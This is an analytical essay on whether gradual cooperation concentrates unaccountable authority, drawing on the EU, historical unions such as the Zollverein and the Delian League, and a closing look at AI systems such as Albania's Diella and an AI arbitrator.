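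The units differ, so only the rough order of size is meaningful. How hard it is to leave also depends on the particular task, not just on the union as a whole. A country may be able to close its borders with little difficulty but find it almost impossible to give up its currency. Webber accepts that leaving was probably easier for Britain than for almost any other member, because it had kept both its border controls and the pound.

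Greece had neither advantage. In a July 2015 referendum, its voters rejected the creditors' terms for further loans by about 61% to 39%. Within days the left-wing government, which had campaigned against austerity, accepted strict terms. Otherwise Greece would probably have had to leave the euro, which would have meant defaulting on its public debt, losing access to foreign loans and likely seeing its banks collapse. The former German chancellor Helmut Schmidt had said the currency's great strength was that "nobody can leave it without damaging his own country".

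Britain's government carried out a referendum vote to leave the EU, at considerable economic cost. Greece held a referendum on the terms of staying in the euro, but its government could not get better ones. After watching Britain's long negotiations, most Eurosceptic parties elsewhere stopped calling for their countries to leave the EU or the euro. Euro members can still refuse to integrate further, as they have so far done with common deposit insurance, but none has found a way to undo earlier steps at an acceptable economic cost.

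## Did Europe end up with unaccountable central power?

If leaving the euro would do a country too much harm, it has to rely on controlling the institutions from inside. Whether EU members and their citizens can do so depends on the last two of the five conditions: whether authority has gathered in one centre, and whether accountability has failed to keep up. Critics who think both have happened say the EU has a "democratic deficit", meaning that it took powers from elected national parliaments without putting equally democratic control in their place.

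Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’*, gives the best-known reply. He calls the European superstate a myth and lists the limits that prevent one. Most of them still hold, though the numbers have moved:

| Limit | In 2002 | In 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Mainly cross-border economic activity, with little role in tax, welfare, defence, policing or education | Still mainly economic, but with joint borrowing and loans for buying weapons |
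| Money | A budget capped near 1.3% of GDP | A budget of about 1% of GDP, under a ceiling of 1.4% of national income |
| Staff | About one-fortieth of the comparable US federal workforce | About 60,000, or roughly one thirty-fifth |
| Force | No army, no police and few investigators | No army, but some armed border guards and a prosecutor's office |
| Votes in the Council | 74–100% of weighted votes | For most laws, 55% of governments representing 65% of the population |

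The largest change is in how much the EU can borrow, which is now far more than its 2026 budget of about €190 billion. Its members have agreed to pay in up to 1.4% of national income if asked, plus another 0.6 percentage points until the EU has repaid the debt of the pandemic recovery fund. Planned spending stays below this ceiling, and the gap, known as headroom, reassures lenders that the EU could call for more money. The European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* explains that headroom also backs the EU's new defence loans. All the governments must still agree to each long-term budget, and the next one, for 2028–34, was under debate in November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

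The EU has also gained some power to investigate and to use force. Frontex has its own armed officers, who work under the host country's command. Since 2021 a European Public Prosecutor's Office has prosecuted fraud against the EU budget in national courts. In June 2026 the Commission proposed giving Europol, the EU's police agency, a bigger role in exchanging data and working inside member states. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, thinks a "European FBI" is still far off, but objects that the proposal widens Europol's powers without closing known gaps in its accountability.

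The limits Moravcsik describes mostly concern what the EU can do with its own money and staff, but the EU governs largely by making rules that others pay to carry out. When an EU law requires a power station to fit a filter, the owner buys the filter and a national inspector checks it, so the EU's budget and payroll barely change. *EU Integration After the Liberal International Order* (Hansen 2026) quotes Daniel Kelemen and Kathleen McNamara, who call the EU a "legal colossus" that has not centralised coercive power.

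In *The European Institutions as an Interest Group* (2009), the economist Roland Vaubel looks at growth instead of size. He reports that the number of EU legal acts more than quadrupled between the early 1970s and the late 1990s, and that staff grew by 85% relative to population between 1968 and 2006. Vaubel thinks the Commission, Parliament, Court and Council all gain power and prestige from centralisation, and that people who favour it are more likely to work for them. These growth rates don't refute Moravcsik, because a small body can double and still be small. Vaubel describes institutions that use every disturbance to win more staff and powers, which is much of what neofunctionalists mean by cultivated spillover, although he says there are hardly any examples of spillover.

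Moravcsik makes exceptions for the Court, the European Central Bank and the Commission's competition officials, which he accepts exercise real power with a good deal of independence. He argues that most democracies also shield these tasks from elections, because voters can't follow every technical question, minorities need protection from majorities, and small groups with a lot at stake can capture elected politicians. A steelmaker, for example, will lobby hard for a tariff that costs each consumer too little to notice. He thinks the EU looks undemocratic mainly because it specialises in such tasks.

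### Nobody to vote out

In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, Follesdal and Hix grant that EU policies may be close to what the average voter wants, but object that nothing ensures they will stay close. Similarly, a benevolent ruler may govern well for years, but the subjects cannot correct the ruler's mistakes and have no assurance that the next ruler will govern well.

Follesdal and Hix argue that democracy needs an open contest over who leads and what the leaders do. Europeans elect national governments mostly on national issues, and they use European elections mostly to punish or reward those governments. No party can offer an alternative team and programme for running the EU. A voter who dislikes the EU's farm policy therefore has no ordinary opposition to support, and may vote for a party that opposes the EU itself.

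Moravcsik doubts that more elections would help, because voters care most about health care, education, crime, pensions and tax, none of which is mainly the EU's responsibility. Follesdal and Hix answer that people begin to care about an issue when parties fight over it, so the lack of party competition over the EU may be why voters are apathetic about it.

Turnout in European Parliament elections gives some support to each side. Majone (2006), in *Is the European Constitutional Settlement Really Successful and Stable?*, points out that it fell from 63% in 1979 to under 46% in 2004, while the Parliament kept gaining powers. It later recovered to about 51% in 2019 and 2024, after the euro and migration crises had made Europe a subject of party conflict.

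The main party groups have also tried to create a contest over leaders by naming candidates for Commission president before each European election since 2014. The largest group's candidate got the job in 2014 and 2024. But in 2019 national leaders nominated Ursula von der Leyen, whom no group had put forward. Voters can therefore influence the choice only when national leaders agree to nominate one of the groups' candidates.

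Majone thinks the democratic deficit is largely a "pseudo-problem", yet he explains its origin more harshly than most critics do. He argues that Monnet's method, which pursues a political goal through economic steps, forces a choice between integration and democracy, and that its followers always choose integration. For example, the European Parliament cannot propose laws itself, as elected parliaments normally can, and has to wait for a proposal from the unelected Commission.

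Majone argues that the weakness of European democracy is a pseudo-problem because Europeans could have full democracy at the European level if they wanted a federal state, and they have never wanted one. In his view, they accept weak European democracy to keep the core of national sovereignty. He adds that very few of the French and Dutch voters who rejected the constitutional treaty in 2005 gave a lack of democracy as their reason.

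That is good evidence that few people want a federation, but weaker evidence that they accept the EU as it is. Voters could accept or reject a treaty in a referendum, but nobody asked them to choose between a smaller EU and one with stronger democratic control. The hospital's fourth agreement was weak evidence of consent for the same reason.

### The central bank

Moravcsik's comparison with national institutions is weakest for the central bank. Majone points out that before the euro, each national parliament could change its central bank's rules by passing a law. The European Central Bank's independence rests on a treaty, so every member state must agree to change it. The bank also defines its goal of stable prices numerically, whereas in Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses how to reach it.

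Majone doesn't blame the bank for this. Governments wrote the rules, and he thinks a very independent bank was probably the best arrangement available with no European government to balance it. But he finds no historical precedent for an independent central bank without a full government beside it.

The lack of a government mattered more after 2008, because only the central bank could act on the necessary scale at the European level. By 2021 its balance sheet had more than quadrupled to almost €9 trillion, according to Albuquerque Matos's *A New Role for the EU Budget*. This is a stock of loans and bonds, not spending, but it is more than 40 times the EU's annual budget.

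When the bank buys a government's bonds, that government can borrow more cheaply. Albuquerque Matos argues that member states came to depend on the bank for affordable credit, and that its targeted programmes deepened the dependence. Countries must comply with the EU's economic rules to qualify for these programmes. The bank therefore has a say over whether a government's budget policy is sound enough to deserve help, a role that goes well beyond setting interest rates.

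Follesdal and Hix place policies on a scale from those with a few technically correct answers, such as food safety, to those that mainly shift money between groups. The more a policy shifts money, the weaker the case for shielding it from elections. They put interest rates near the technical end. Support for particular governments surely lies further from that end, since it helps some countries' taxpayers and may expose others to losses.

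Germany's Constitutional Court raised a similar objection. In 2015 the European Central Bank began buying government bonds on a large scale because inflation was close to zero, and by late 2019 the purchases exceeded €2 trillion. German citizens challenged the programme in the Constitutional Court, which asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling. The Court of Justice approved the programme in 2018, but on 5 May 2020 the German judges refused to follow its ruling. They held that the bank had not shown that it had weighed the programme's aim against its effects on savers, house prices and public debt. Unless the bank showed this within three months, they ruled, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part.

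The bank supplied documents through the Bundesbank, the German parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against Germany for defying the Court of Justice, then closed them after the German government promised to respect the priority of EU law. The citizens who sued got a fuller explanation but no change of policy. Their case also showed that a national court could in practice obstruct a bond-buying programme, because the bank buys most government bonds through national central banks and a court could order one of them to stop.

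### Loans with conditions

When Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus needed rescue loans, officials from the Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund negotiated the conditions. The three became known as the troika. Before each instalment, they checked whether the government had kept its promises. The conditions went well beyond the narrow mandate on Moravcsik's list. Greece, for instance, had to cut pensions and, in 2012, lower its minimum wage by 22%.

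Euro-area finance ministers approved the terms of the loans in the Eurogroup, which the treaties describe as an informal meeting. Albuquerque Matos reports that it shaped every major decision about the euro area during the crisis. Germany's parliament had to vote on the loans, so Germans who disliked them could hold their own ministers responsible. Greeks could replace only their own government, and when they did so in January 2015, the new government faced the same creditors.

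Courts gave little help to people harmed by the terms of rescue loans. In 2013 the terms of the Cypriot rescue cost large depositors at two banks much of their savings, and some of them sued the Commission and the European Central Bank. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could not annul the agreement, because governments had set up the rescue fund under a separate treaty, outside EU law. The Court said the Commission could owe damages if it signed terms that broke EU law, but it rejected the depositors' claims. In 2020 it ruled that people could not claim damages for acts of the Eurogroup, since the Eurogroup was not an EU body.

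Lenders normally set conditions, taxpayers in the creditor countries were taking a real risk, and the four governments had asked for the loans. But one of the three negotiators, the European Central Bank, controlled the emergency credit that kept the borrowers' banks open. In November 2010 its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to the Irish finance minister that the bank could authorise more of this credit only if Ireland committed in writing to several steps, starting with a request for a rescue. The bank published the letter four years later. Ireland's government kept the formal authority to decide whether to ask for a loan but lost much of the real authority.

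The creditor governments, each of which could veto major loans, held much of this power. But to people in Dublin or Athens, it must have made little difference whether the terms came from a central institution or from other countries acting through one.

### Governing by emergency

The clearest recent changes in who can block a decision come from Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It lets the Council take measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when supplies run short, and give financial help to a member state hit by an exceptional event. The Commission proposes the measures and governments decide by majority, without a vote in the European Parliament.

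*Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) counts five regulations adopted under that article in the first twelve years after the Lisbon Treaty, in response to the euro crisis, migration and the pandemic. The Council adopted six more in 2022 and 2023, nearly all on energy, and two in 2025. The first of the 2025 regulations, Security Action for Europe (SAFE), lets the EU borrow up to €150 billion and lend it to member states for defence equipment.

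Parliament supported the loans but objected to being excluded. In August 2025 it asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation but keep its effects in force until the EU replaced it with a law passed in the ordinary way. The case was still pending in May 2026, when the defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said that a defeat would not automatically stop the programme (Bonini, *Kubilius*, 2026). By the end of October, as the first round closed, the Commission had approved a €5.4 billion loan for Hungary (Euronews, *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan*, 2026). A victory for Parliament would therefore limit future uses of Article 122 more than this one. Chieze, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court to uphold the regulation and warns that emergency procedures are becoming normal.

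The second regulation concerned €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of it held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. The EU froze the assets in 2022 as a foreign-policy sanction. All 27 governments had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to make the freeze last until a qualified majority votes to end it, on a proposal from the Commission. This is as if the five hospitals unanimously lent the system control of their drug store for six months at a time, then decided by majority that the loan would continue until most of them voted to stop it.

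The regulation sets conditions for releasing the money. Russia must end the war and pay reparations, and its actions must no longer seriously threaten the EU's economy. The Commission has to complete its first annual review by the end of 2026.

Few people sympathise with the Russian central bank, but the objections are to how the EU froze its assets. Hungary's prime minister at the time, Viktor Orbán, called the step unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly said that it should not set a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy, so the Council had no right to decide it by majority. The Russian central bank has brought its own case before the EU's General Court, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing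 its assets* (2026).

Article 122 still requires a large majority of governments to agree, so it doesn't give power to a single institution. But it removes two of the checks on Moravcsik's list, the individual veto and Parliament's consent, when the stakes are high. Governments have not used it in every case. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested that it could also authorise a loan to Ukraine based on the frozen assets. Within days, EU leaders instead agreed to lend €90 billion from joint borrowing and exempted three reluctant members from the cost.

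### Reasons, reversal and replacement

The three tests of accountability give different results for the Commission, the Court and the central bank, mainly on reversal and replacement:

| | Reasons | Reversal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Must justify its legal acts and answer questions in Parliament | The Court can annul its decisions; governments and Parliament can reject its proposals | Parliament can dismiss it by a two-thirds vote; a new one takes office every five years |
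| Court of Justice | Publishes reasoned judgments, but no votes or dissents | A new law can change its reading of an old law; only a unanimous treaty change can alter its reading of a treaty | Governments appoint judges for renewable six-year terms; only the Court can remove one early |
| European Central Bank | Publishes accounts of its meetings, and its president answers questions in Parliament | The Court can annul unlawful decisions; no elected body can overrule it | Governments choose its president for a single eight-year term; only the Court can remove one early |

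Parliament can dismiss the Commission, but this power is hard to use. Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in 1999 when it faced likely dismissal over mismanagement. In July 2025 Parliament rejected a motion to dismiss Ursula von der Leyen's Commission by 360 votes to 175.

EU authority is widest in regulating the market, from chemicals and farming to online platforms, but several institutions share that authority and national officials carry out most of the work. Accountability has partly kept up. The European Parliament began as a consultative assembly of national delegates. Its members are now elected, and it has an equal say with national ministers over most laws. Voters still cannot replace one European government with another, which is a serious gap, but no single institution controls market regulation.

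Europe has concentrated some authority in central institutions. The central bank sets monetary policy, the Court interprets the treaties, and the Commission enforces competition and platform rules, though companies can and often do challenge its fines in court. The central bank comes closest to the unaccountable power that step-by-step cooperation is feared to produce, because the crisis increased its influence without a matching increase in control by the people affected.

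Rescue lending failed all three tests for many people in the borrowing countries. They learned of some demands years later, they had almost no way to overturn the terms in their own courts or the Court of Justice, and they could not vote out those who had set them. The lenders had this power only as long as a country needed the loans, and the last Greek programme ended in 2018.

Foreign policy has a different defect, which is that the Court of Justice can review few decisions. Authority is not concentrated, because each government can veto most decisions. In September 2026 the General Court rejected Hungary's challenge to the use of profits from frozen Russian assets for military aid to Ukraine, holding that it had no jurisdiction over such political and strategic choices (Euractiv, *Avoirs russes gelés*). The EU has negotiated terms for joining the European Convention on Human Rights, which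 could let the human rights court in Strasbourg examine foreign-policy acts that the EU's judges cannot. The Court of Justice blocked an earlier agreement partly for that reason. It is due to hear arguments on the new one on 7 and 8 December 2026, and Butler (2026) argues in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* that it should block this one too.

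## Has step-by-step cooperation centralised power anywhere else?

Political scientists took Europe as their main case because integration had gone unusually far there. Europe can therefore help explain how the process works, but it is a poor guide to how often the process succeeds, because looking only at a successful case makes success seem more likely than it is.

The early neofunctionalists hoped for a theory that would work anywhere. Critics objected that it assumes developed, diversified economies and democratic governments, and Niemann and Schmitter agree. Schmitter lists some of Europe's advantages. Every member was a democracy whose citizens could organise across borders. NATO handled defence. The countries also differed in size, wealth and products in ways that cut across each other, so no member came first in everything.

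Nye (1965), in *Patterns and Catalysts in Regional Integration*, asked whether states can form larger unions without force. Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, in *International Integration*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s, observe that central authority has most often been imposed by conquerors. According to Schmitter, existing nation-states came about through war, revolution, dynastic marriage or anti-colonial struggle, and none came about through spillover.

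### Central America and East Africa

In the 1960s several groups of poorer countries set up common markets, giving the theorists something to compare with Europe. In *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration*, Haas and Schmitter (1964) proposed nine things to check. Four concern the members before they form the union: whether they are of similar size, how much they already trade, how freely groups can organise, and whether their elites want compatible things. Two concern the founding: what the governments hope to gain and what powers they give the union. The last three concern what happens afterwards: how members make decisions, whether trade grows, and how well governments adapt.

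Nye (1970), in *Comparing Common Markets*, gave more weight to perceptions. In his revised model, integration is more likely to advance if members think they share the benefits fairly and their external situation requires unity, and if the visible costs are low or fall on outsiders.

The Central American Common Market did well at first. Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua signed its main treaty in 1960, Costa Rica soon joined, and trade among the five grew roughly eightfold by 1968. The governments had foreseen a quarrel over where factories would go. Under one scheme, a single plant would supply the whole region with a product, and no country could have a second such plant until all five had a first. But only a handful of plants opened under it. Most new industry went to Guatemala and El Salvador, and Honduras complained that it was paying high prices for its neighbours' goods.

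In July 1969 El Salvador invaded Honduras, which had begun to evict Salvadoran settlers under a land reform. The war lasted about four days and killed thousands of people. Honduras stopped trading with El Salvador, and at the end of 1970 it also restored tariffs on goods from the other members of the common market. Eight years of growing trade within the market had not given either government enough reason to avoid the war, although the market did not cause it.

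East Africa began with more integration than Europe had. Under British rule, Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) shared a currency, a customs union, railways, harbours and an airline. These links were not enough to produce a central government. The three leaders announced in June 1963 that they would federate within the year, but they never did, and from 1966 each country issued its own money. Haas and colleagues attribute the failure to growing national feeling and to local development, which made people expect less from a federation.

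The main economic quarrel was over Kenya's lead. *The Salience of Gains in Third-World Integrative Systems* (Mytelka, 1973) found that in both the East African and Central American unions, the larger a member's economy, the more industries it had. New firms in East Africa tended to settle in Nairobi, which already had suppliers, banks and customers. Tanzania and Uganda then bought Kenyan goods that they might have made themselves or imported more cheaply from elsewhere.

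In principle, Kenya could have paid its partners to stay. Suppose the common market raised Kenya's yearly income by 12 units and lowered Tanzania's by 2. Any payment between 2 and 12 would leave both better off. But nobody could measure the gains this exactly, and Mytelka points out that such payments are a real sacrifice for a government that is itself short of money. The 1967 treaty that created the East African Community included two substitutes. Poorer members could tax some imports from richer ones, and a new development bank had to lend 38.75% of its money in Tanzania, 38.75% in Uganda and 22.5% in Kenya, but the bank was too small to move much industry.

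Compromise became politically impossible after Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in 1971, because the Tanzanian president, Julius Nyerere, refused to meet him. The Community's highest authority consisted of the three presidents, so it never met again. In 1977 the airline broke up, Tanzania closed its border with Kenya, and the Community collapsed. A mediator took until 1984 to settle who owned what. The shared services were costly to divide, but this did not hold the Community together, partly because each government could take over the trains, docks and planes on its own territory.

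Honduras had pulled back, as Schmitter expects of a very dissatisfied member. He and Haas also thought that perfectly matched gains would produce little change. The Latin American Free Trade Association came close to testing that, because its members, Mexico and most of South America, bargained over tariffs so that each would gain about as much as it gave. *The Rise and the Decline of Latin American Economic Integration* (Wionczek, 1970) reports that by 1970 the association had publicly admitted that it was failing. Some dissatisfied members formed the smaller Andean Group. *Latin American Regional Integration* reports that many considered this group the most successful union in the developing world, even though one member had left.

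Disputes over unequal gains therefore seem to push integration forward only if the union can compensate the losers, or if leaving would hurt them more than staying. Europe compensated them with farm subsidies and later regional funds. Schmitter adds that leaving hurts a country least early on, before firms and officials have adapted to the common rules, and that a single country's defection can stop the whole process. Honduras's defection did much to stop integration in Central America.

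### The German customs union

Nineteenth-century Germany looks like a better precedent. On 1 January 1834, eighteen German states with about 23 million people formed a customs union, the *Zollverein*. In 1871 most of the German states outside Austria became one empire, but this sequence doesn't by itself show that the customs union led to the empire.

Joining was voluntary in roughly Gruber's sense. Prussia's lands lay across the main trade routes of northern Germany, so a small state that stayed outside paid duty to send its goods through them. Prussia also made membership attractive. The members divided the customs revenue by population, which favoured the poorer states, and each could veto common policy. Haas and Schmitter credit the union's success to the size of the Prussian market and the tact of Prussian officials, who sometimes accepted short-term losses to keep their partners content.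 They also report that these officials had no plan in 1834 to unite Germany and added that aim only after 1850.

The union became hard to leave. Its treaties ran for fixed terms, so Prussia could threaten not to renew them. In 1862 Prussia negotiated a trade treaty with France and told its partners to accept the terms or lose the customs union. Bavaria and Württemberg disliked the treaty but gave in two years later. Their veto gave them little power because Prussia could form a new union without them.

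Yet when Prussia and Austria went to war in 1866, most of the larger members of the customs union fought on Austria's side, among them Bavaria, Saxony, Württemberg, Hanover and Baden. Three decades of shared tariffs had not determined which power they wanted to lead Germany. Prussia won within weeks, annexed Hanover and several smaller states, and brought the rest of the north into a federation under its leadership.

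The southern states stayed independent but remained in the customs union, which Prussia now redesigned. A customs parliament and a council took decisions by majority, and every state except Prussia lost its veto. This was a real transfer of authority, and what the south stood to lose by leaving the union helps explain why it agreed. But it did not make southerners want a common government. When they elected their members of the customs parliament in 1868, opponents of Prussia won a majority of the seats in Bavaria and every seat in Württemberg. The south joined the empire only during the war against France in 1870–71.

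Haas and Schmitter conclude that, even with all these advantages, "a short war was still required". Nye excludes the German case as "coercive integration", because one partner's wishes largely determined the result. Excluding it makes sense in a theory of peaceful cooperation, but participants who agree to cooperate can't be sure that the arrangement will stay peaceful, and the early steps may decide who would win a conflict.

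### Ships and money in the Delian League

Step-by-step cooperation also centralised power among the Greek cities that allied with Athens in 478 BC. The Persians had invaded Greece and lost, and the cities of the Aegean wanted protection and revenge. They disliked the Spartan commander and asked the Athenians to lead instead. The allies met on the island of Delos and kept a common treasury there. Some supplied warships and the others paid money.

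In book 1, chapter 99 of his history of the later war with Sparta, the Athenian general Thucydides explains how this alliance became an empire, and he blames the allies themselves. Most of them disliked long campaigns away from home, so they arranged to pay money instead of providing ships. Athens spent the money on its own fleet, and allies that later rebelled lacked the equipment and experience to fight.

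Some invented numbers show why the change was so easy to miss. Suppose Athens has 100 ships and ten allies have 10 each. Together they can send 200 ships against Persia, and if the allies all turned against Athens, they could match it. Now let the allies replace a share $c$ of their ships with money, which pays for the same number of Athenian ships. The ratio of Athenian to allied ships becomes

$$\frac{100 + 100c}{100(1-c)}$$

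Once Athens has replaced half the allied ships with its own, it has three ships for every allied one, and at 90% it has nineteen. The league still sends 200 ships against Persia, so anyone judging the arrangement by its official purpose would see no difference, and might even see an improvement, since a single fleet trains together.

Allies that had their own ships still lost when they acted alone. Naxos tried to leave in about 470 BC, Thasos in 465 and Samos in 440. All three had fleets, but Athens besieged and defeated each of them, using ships that other allies had paid for. How much a city lost by leaving therefore depended heavily on what the others had already given up. Envoys from Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, told the Spartans in 428 that the allies had been too numerous to organise a common defence, and that Athens had led the stronger ones against the weaker before turning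 on the strong. By then Athens had moved the treasury to its own territory and required allied citizens to bring many serious cases to its courts.

The league comes closer than any other case here to meeting all five conditions. The allies chose Athens as leader, most chose to pay, and authority gathered in one city that they could neither overrule nor replace. But after Athens forced Naxos to stay, other allies knew that refusing was dangerous, so the later steps were hardly voluntary. It is also unclear how much each step created a need for the next, since Athenian ambition explains much of the growth.

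Thucydides was writing decades later, and blaming the allies suited Athenian readers. Many small cities could never have kept a useful fleet, because one warship needed a crew of about 200, so paying was sensible for them. Still, Athenian inscriptions of the payments confirm that nearly all the members were paying money by the middle of the century.

Athens's second alliance is a rough comparison. In 377 BC Athens was recruiting allies again, this time against Sparta, and it promised in writing not to demand tribute or install garrisons. The allies had their own council, in which Athens had no seat. Athens did not keep every promise, and in 357 Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium rebelled. They had their own ships, acted together and had help from a neighbouring ruler. Two years later Athens let them go. Athens was weaker by then, which also helped them, but the contrast with Naxos and Thasos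 is what we would expect if the ability to act independently and together made the difference.

### Agencies that never merged

Worldwide, cooperation has spread much as Mitrany hoped. The United Nations system includes 15 specialised agencies, which handle matters such as mail, aviation, health and weather. Each has its own members, budget and governing body, and together they have not become anything like a government.

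Wolfram Hanreider, who wrote the part of *International Integration* on the world level, thought that such agencies' tasks were too technical and specialised to spill over into politics. More contact between countries doesn't guarantee integration either. Hanreider points out that full mergers of sovereign states have become rarer towards the modern age, although contact has never been so frequent. Governments sometimes respond to dependence by trying to reduce it, for instance with restrictions on trade in important materials.

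Separate agencies are also easier to leave. When the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, it could keep its place in the bodies that deal with aviation and mail. If one organisation had run health, aviation and mail, the United States would have had to give up far more to leave.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt nevertheless argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that a world state will eventually form. He thinks a struggle for recognition, an idea he took from Hegel, will drive the process. People and states want others to accept them as equals with rights of their own, and those who are refused will eventually fight for it. As weapons become more destructive, even weak states can seriously harm strong ones that refuse them recognition. States therefore move by stages from coexistence to agreed rules, then to defending each other, and finally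 to a common authority that controls the legitimate use of organised violence. Wendt thinks any earlier stage is unstable, because some state can still attack or dominate another.

Kant made an earlier version of this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he thought that repeated wars would drive states into a federation. But he also feared that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Hobbes saw less need for a world state. He argued that life without a government is miserable for individuals, but that states can protect their own subjects' work even when no one rules over the states.

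Wendt's prediction of a world state could come true without supporting the worry about step-by-step cooperation, because it does not depend on postal agreements or disease control. He also does not require a single ruler or the abolition of national armies, so his world state might divide its authority among many bodies. "Inevitable" is too strong, since a dominant power might keep others down for a very long time, or states might recognise each other as equals without forming a world state. Wendt gives no deadline, so the continued absence of a world state cannot prove him wrong.

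### What the centralising cases had in common

| Case | Strongest member | What the others gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central America | None dominant | Most tariffs on each other's goods | Honduras withdrew after a war |
| East Africa | Kenya, in industry | Separate transport services and, until 1966, currencies | Broke up in 1977 |
| German customs union | Prussia, in trade and arms | Their own tariffs, but not their armies | An empire, after two wars |
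| Delian League | Athens, at sea | Mostly their warships | An Athenian empire |
| World agencies | None over all of them | Very little | Many separate bodies |

In both cases that ended in a central government, one member was much stronger than the rest and used force. Kenya's partners had a grievance over its lead in industry, but that lead didn't enable Kenya to stop them from leaving. Athens and Prussia could stop their partners, though Prussia had to defeat their armies to do so, while Athens mostly faced cities that had stopped maintaining fleets.

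The thirteen American states show that a union can centralise without a dominant member or a conquest, but they did so openly. In 1787 delegates wrote a constitution for a new national government and state conventions voted on it, so nobody had to infer the result from a series of smaller agreements. It still took a civil war to settle whether a state could leave.

Five cases, and a sixth mentioned in passing, are too few to establish a general rule, and the two empires are famous partly because they became empires. But the cases help to explain why Europe centralised more power than East Africa but less than Germany. Schmitter notes that European governments left security out of the process, so the EU never acquired the military mobilisation and central taxation that concentrated power in earlier states. Its members kept their armies, tax offices and civil services. The national currency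 is probably the closest European equivalent of the allies' ships, and Britain still had its own when it left the EU.

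## Which coordinating roles do AI systems hold now?

The hospitals' system is invented, but by late 2026 real AI systems were doing parts of its job. A simple way to judge such a system's authority is to ask what happens if the people in charge do nothing. If the system gives advice, nothing changes until someone acts on it. If it executes tasks under approval, it prepares the whole action, but someone must approve it before it takes effect. If it decides, its choices take effect unless someone steps in. For example, a rota that a head nurse uses as a first draft is advice. If the rota goes out to staff when she clicks "approve", the system is executing under approval, and if it goes out every morning without her approval, the system is deciding.

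Most AI use involves no coordination, because the system doesn't allocate, match, schedule, mediate or decide among several parties. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures, and that the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in November 2026 that 16% of US employees use AI at work every day and 53% at least a few times a year. These figures include uses such as asking a chatbot to shorten an email, and they don't show how many organisations let a system assign work or settle disputes. Evidence on that has to come from individual cases.

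### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) reports that Diella would independently assess every bid for a public contract, and that Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Choosing among firms competing for public money would have been a significant decision-making role.

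Diella has not taken up that role. It began as a chatbot in January 2025, and according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Rama now says it will "eventually" help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. The government has not fully explained how. Diella did not gain formal authority either, because the presidential decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for the virtual minister.

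Rama later presented a new model of public purchasing, described in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* by the government's Media and Information Agency. He said the government was only now ready to start building the electronic system. Diella would keep a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents. It would also oversee the technical specifications, price ceilings and methods for evaluating bids, but decision-making "will remain human". The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

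In Albania, the body gaining authority is a human one, the central purchasing operator that now buys on behalf of the ministries. This still affects how much Diella's advice will matter, because a system attached to a central buyer could influence contracts across the government rather than just one ministry's, even if officials signed every contract.

Whoever maintains such a system can also influence its advice. Prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The investigation continues, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. By Rama's figures, contracts negotiated with a supplier without competition fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If those figures are right, Albania achieved its largest improvement before any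 AI had evaluated a tender.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private third party settle their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the result, called an award. The American Arbitration Association, which administers many such cases, launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes in November 2025. It handles only cases with two parties and no hearing. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the procedure:

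1. Both parties agree to use the system, then submit their claims, evidence and legal arguments in writing.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties correct the summaries or comment on them.
3. The AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and issues the final award.

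Formally, this is execution under approval, because no draft takes effect until the arbitrator signs it. It is harder to establish how much the arbitrator really decides. An arbitrator who reads only the AI's summaries, instead of studying the original documents, has to judge the draft by relying on the system that wrote it, which gives that system much of the real authority. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it unchanged.

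The association has since opened the system to commercial disputes. Before the first case, American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) had already announced plans for more industries, more kinds of dispute and larger claims. Monnet also planned in advance how tasks would spread. The difference is that settling construction disputes by AI did not make it awkward to settle other commercial disputes without it. The association also offers a separate tool, the Resolution Simulator, which predicts an outcome from one party's submissions. American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* stresses that this prediction is not binding, so it is only advice.

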